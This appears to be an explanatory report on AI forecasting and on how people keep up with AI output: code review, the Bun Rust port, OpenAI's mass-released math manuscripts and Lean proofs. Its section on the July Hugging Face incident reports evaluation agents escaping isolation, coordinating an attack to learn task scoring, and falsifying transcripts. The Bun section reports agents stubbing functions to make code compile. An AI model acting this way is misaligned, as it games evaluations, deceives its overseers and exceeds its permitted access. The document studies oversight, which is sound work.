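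Early in 2026 the scenario's forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they predicted. Later evidence supports some of the scenario's claims better than others. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding at Anthropic shows that the acceleration of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam thinks the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, since Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI sped up their work mostly by assisting them, which does not require it to finish long tasks alone.

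On the forecasting website Metaculus, users' median date for the first general AI system has moved later even as models have improved rapidly. It was 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. The estimated time remaining was therefore about the same as it had been a year and a half earlier.

The wording of that question may be part of the explanation. To count as general under its rules, a system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car robotically. Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, had a median of August 2028 in July 2026. It requires a system that can pass a type of conversation test from a contest that has not taken place for years, and also explore an old video game. Each date depends on when a system can meet the last of the requirements, so forecasters can raise their opinion of AI at mathematics and programming without changing the date.

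### Capability and its effects on work

Predicting what happens when people use AI is a separate problem from predicting what models can do. Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI tools affected the speed of sixteen experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. It chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Beforehand, economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning specialists predicted 38%, and the programmers predicted 24%. Tasks instead took about 20% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

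Many forecasters therefore underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and were too optimistic about its practical use in the same few years. The experiment was small and the tools it tested are now old, but the programmers misjudged their own speed, which is a strong reason to distrust later surveys in which employees estimate how much AI helps them.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that the new data give an unreliable signal because programmers had become reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. One told METR that working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking".

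Such reluctance hides the largest gains. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the programmer keeps four of the five affected tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only about 8%. People who depend on a technology are hard to study without it, so this method may become less accurate as the technology's effects grow.

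In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real assignments from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy also depend on assumptions about prices, regulation, and how quickly firms reorganise. Errors can cancel out. A forecaster who expected weak models and rapid adoption might be wrong about both and still predict national productivity quite well. Another who correctly foresaw the progress on FrontierMath might predict an economic boom that did not arrive on time, as people did with computers in the 1980s. The first forecaster would seem wiser if judged only by productivity figures, at least until adoption caught up.

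## Keeping up with what AI systems produce

A forecaster can know how many tasks a model completes without looking at any of the results. People who rely on those results need to know more, such as what the code does, why the proof works, or what a group of agents did last week. In 2026 several groups recorded how they tried to find this out and how much of the output they left unread.

### Code that fewer people read

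Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the shared code. Colleagues catch mistakes through these reviews and learn what the code contains.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

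The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold. The company made up most of the difference with automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests that received | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

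Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people commented on roughly two-thirds more of them than before, even though the share they commented on had fallen. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month while approving twice as many changes silently, as one would expect from someone short of time. This does not prove that people understood less, since a reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully.

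The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed almost flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they could not rule out hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. These figures are even weaker evidence about understanding. A program can work well for years even though nobody at the company can explain it, and the problem may appear only when somebody has to change it.

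When people do review AI-written code, they seem to take it seriously. At this company, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from most agents drew more comments than people's, but that agents' pull requests merged faster, perhaps because agents had narrower tasks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, and a finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review.

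AI developers have a similar problem with their own open-source code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people were writing fewer comments per thousand lines. AI-written pull requests were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to receive a human review. Weighting the analysis by contributor eliminated this gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

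Reviewers also use AI to keep up. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. A good explanation can save time, but people easily mistake familiarity with an explanation for the ability to give it themselves. Still, 89% checked whether AI comments on a pull request were valid.

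### What the supervisor of the Bun port understood

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 he used a pre-release Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was describing his employer's product.

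The original code had 535,496 lines of Zig. Using up to 64 copies of Claude at once, Sumner completed and merged the port in 11 days, and the merged change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or roughly a working year.

Sumner therefore had to choose what to read. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and he read the resulting guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. During the port, he read the agents' output for signs of trouble and compared a lot of old and new code side by side. He left the line-by-line checking to other copies of Claude, which saw only the changes and were told to look for mistakes. He also checked that these copies were finding mistakes.

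This gave Sumner a good understanding of how the process was going wrong. At one point the agents made code compile by replacing difficult functions with placeholders, and wrote long comments to justify this. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

To check that the finished program worked, he relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks on most systems. The tests were written in a third language, so they ran unchanged on the new version. Rust's compiler also catches many memory errors before a program can run, except in the roughly 4% of Bun's Rust code where programmers are responsible for some of those checks.

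The port passed every test and still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line checked a value and also updated a record. Zig always ran the whole line, but Rust left it out of the version released to users, so the record never changed. Someone comparing the two lines would probably have thought the translation was correct.

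Sumner could not predict the result of his own project five days ahead. On 9 May, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, he said there was a very high chance he would throw the code away, but he merged it on 14 May. By July, Willison (2026) had found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which indicated that the new version was already in wide use.

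Understanding a port is easier than understanding a new program. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, over a year, and the Rust version copied its structure closely. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust code too. The team knew what the program was supposed to do, and why, before Claude wrote any of the Rust version. Developers at the company studied by He and colleagues had less prior understanding to rely on, because much of their additional work was new features.

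### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model produced. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question about how hard some problems are for computers. Each result took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

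The first corrections came within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

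In Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, more than three dozen mathematicians describe the release in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". The headline suggests they will need years to make sense of it. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about 28 years to check all 722. There are enough mathematicians to finish much sooner, but often only a few know a particular subject well enough, and they would have to put their own research aside.

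Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a more organised way of checking. They gave several AI systems ten problems that had arisen in mathematicians' own research, and published the human solutions, the AI solutions and the referees' reports. Referees could compare each AI solution with one that a person already understood. OpenAI's release was about 72 times as large, and newly solved problems have no human solution to compare with the AI's.

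By mid-October, mathematicians had not confirmed the main claims. Checking a major result normally takes months or years, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against them. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted also did not endorse the findings.

OpenAI supplied some useful records, including the number of problems attempted and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports objections to the company's decision to keep the model closed. A mathematician who gets stuck on a colleague's paper can write to the colleague, but people outside OpenAI could not question the model that had produced these papers. The company planned workshops and conferences about the results, and said that future releases should explain proofs better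 and show which results depend on others. The Association for Human Mathematics had already called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

### What a Lean proof checks

OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at the centre of Lean checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. An author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and Lean will accept the file but warn that the proof has a gap. OpenAI had released ten results in August with Lean proofs without such gaps, according to Quartz (2026). In October it said it had formalised 300 main results, compared with 719 manuscripts in total.

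Lean can establish that a proof is valid without anyone understanding it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out. This can be difficult. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing a number by zero gives zero. An author who forgets these conventions can write a formal statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. A definition can also be so restrictive that nothing satisfies it, which makes any claim about all the objects it describes trivially true.

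Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof, so Lean still saves a lot of work. But a reader can confirm that a theorem is true without understanding why.

Mathematicians have had trouble keeping up with what computers produce before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations in their proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a proof assistant had verified the whole argument. Few people now doubt the theorem, but nobody has found a short proof that makes it clear why four colours are enough.

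Mathematicians want to know why a result is true partly because the explanation helps them solve other problems. Mint reports doubts about whether the AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to build on. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician writes that some of the released papers were incomprehensible even to experts. It was too early to tell whether those experts needed more time or better explanations, or whether some of the proofs were beyond them.

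Writing a formal proof can help people understand an argument. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his difficult proofs in Lean. A group finished in July 2022, and Scholze said during the work that it had taught him what made his argument work. OpenAI's formal proofs may not have this benefit. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 hours were spent formalising and verifying it. If software did nearly all of the formalising, hardly anyone would have learned the proof that way.

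OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments in its August release, and that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians objected to the release's academic standards. Explaining a proof is harder than taking responsibility for it. According to noze, human authors wrote a companion paper for an AI-generated proof from May. Writing such papers to explain 372 groups of results would take far longer than producing the results did.

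### Reconstructing a week in July

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left a very large record. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another during an evaluation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, concentrating on 7 to 13 July.

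The board contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, because the agents had split most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the agents had written out. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, they contained about two billion words, which would take about 45 years to read at eight hours a day.

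The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They used AI agents to do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check the conclusions against the original messages, but a short passage often made no sense without a lot of context.

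Some of the analysis agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while, and the investigators expected that they had missed others. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled them. Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read so much in six days.

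Even so, they established when the board began, which agents coordinated the work, and when activity peaked. The main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation scored its tasks. They learned much of this from messages and reasoning in more or less readable English. Agents that communicated only in compressed data would have been much harder to investigate.

Access made a large difference. On the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They traced 100 random messages to the transcripts and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not question the main model involved, and most transcripts had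 small gaps. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were easy to spot.

The report appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the week it described. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. If a similar incident happened every month and each took six weeks to investigate, one team would keep falling further behind. In a post that The Code reproduces, one investigator said they had gained "some understanding of the events" and expected such work to get harder.

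### How professionals made sense of AI

People who work in AI also have trouble keeping up with new information about the field as a whole. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They also used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. They then asked the interviewees about their experience of these topics and how the topics were related.

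The study identified four difficulties from the interviews: keeping up with new information, discussing AI with people outside one's own group, deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society, and choosing between conflicting goals. Because the study was designed to develop a theory rather than test one, it cannot show how common these difficulties are. But the interviewees were professionals, and all the interviews took place before agents wrote most of the code at companies like the one He and colleagues studied.

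Interviewees coped partly by using frames, ready-made ways of interpreting something new. Anthis and colleagues describe three debates between competing frames. The first, about method, is whether AI comes from rules that experts write or from abilities that emerge as developers add computing power. The second, about mind, is whether an AI system is a tool or more like a colleague or companion. The third, about morality, is mainly whether to slow AI development or speed it up.

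A frame lets people start reasoning before they know the details, and it affects what they think to check. Sumner had separate copies of Claude review the code because, in his words, the one that wrote it "wants the code to get accepted". That precaution was sensible whether or not Claude wants anything. Wijk and colleagues considered whether their analysis agents might be deceiving them, which someone who thought of the agents as search software would be unlikely to ask. But people may keep relying on a frame after the technology has changed. Anthis and colleagues also warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to particular frames.

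### What a sample can miss

When there is too much to read, a supervisor can read a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the items are faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* items contains no faults is approximately

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 3% of items are faulty, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing no faulty ones. Someone who checks 100 random items and finds no faults can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of all the items are faulty. In a set of 63,000 messages, that could still mean nearly 1,900 faulty ones.

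A sample like this can show what most of the agents were doing, but it isn't a reliable way to find one important mistake. If Sumner had read a random tenth of the new code, it would probably have contained about two of the 19 faults, and he might not have recognised either. Tests, compilers and Lean are better at finding rare mistakes because they can check everything, but they find only the kinds of mistake they were built to detect.

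Summaries also need checking, whether people or machines write them, because both make mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives a useful step-by-step account of the port, but it reports about 1,600 compiler errors, while Sumner wrote 16,000. A reader could find the discrepancy in minutes because Sumner's account was public. Mathematicians checking a summary of the unreleased model's reasoning did not have the same access to the original.

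Sumner could assign Bun's files to different agents because the original program had a clear structure. Mathematicians can divide manuscripts by subject, but they also need to know which results depend on others, as the sign error that affected three papers showed. On the message board, an agent's behaviour often depended on requests from other agents, so the investigators had to follow messages from one transcript to another.

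He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and keeping track of the code that people no longer review. An engineer investigating a failure could then see which parts nobody had reviewed, although the records would not explain the code.
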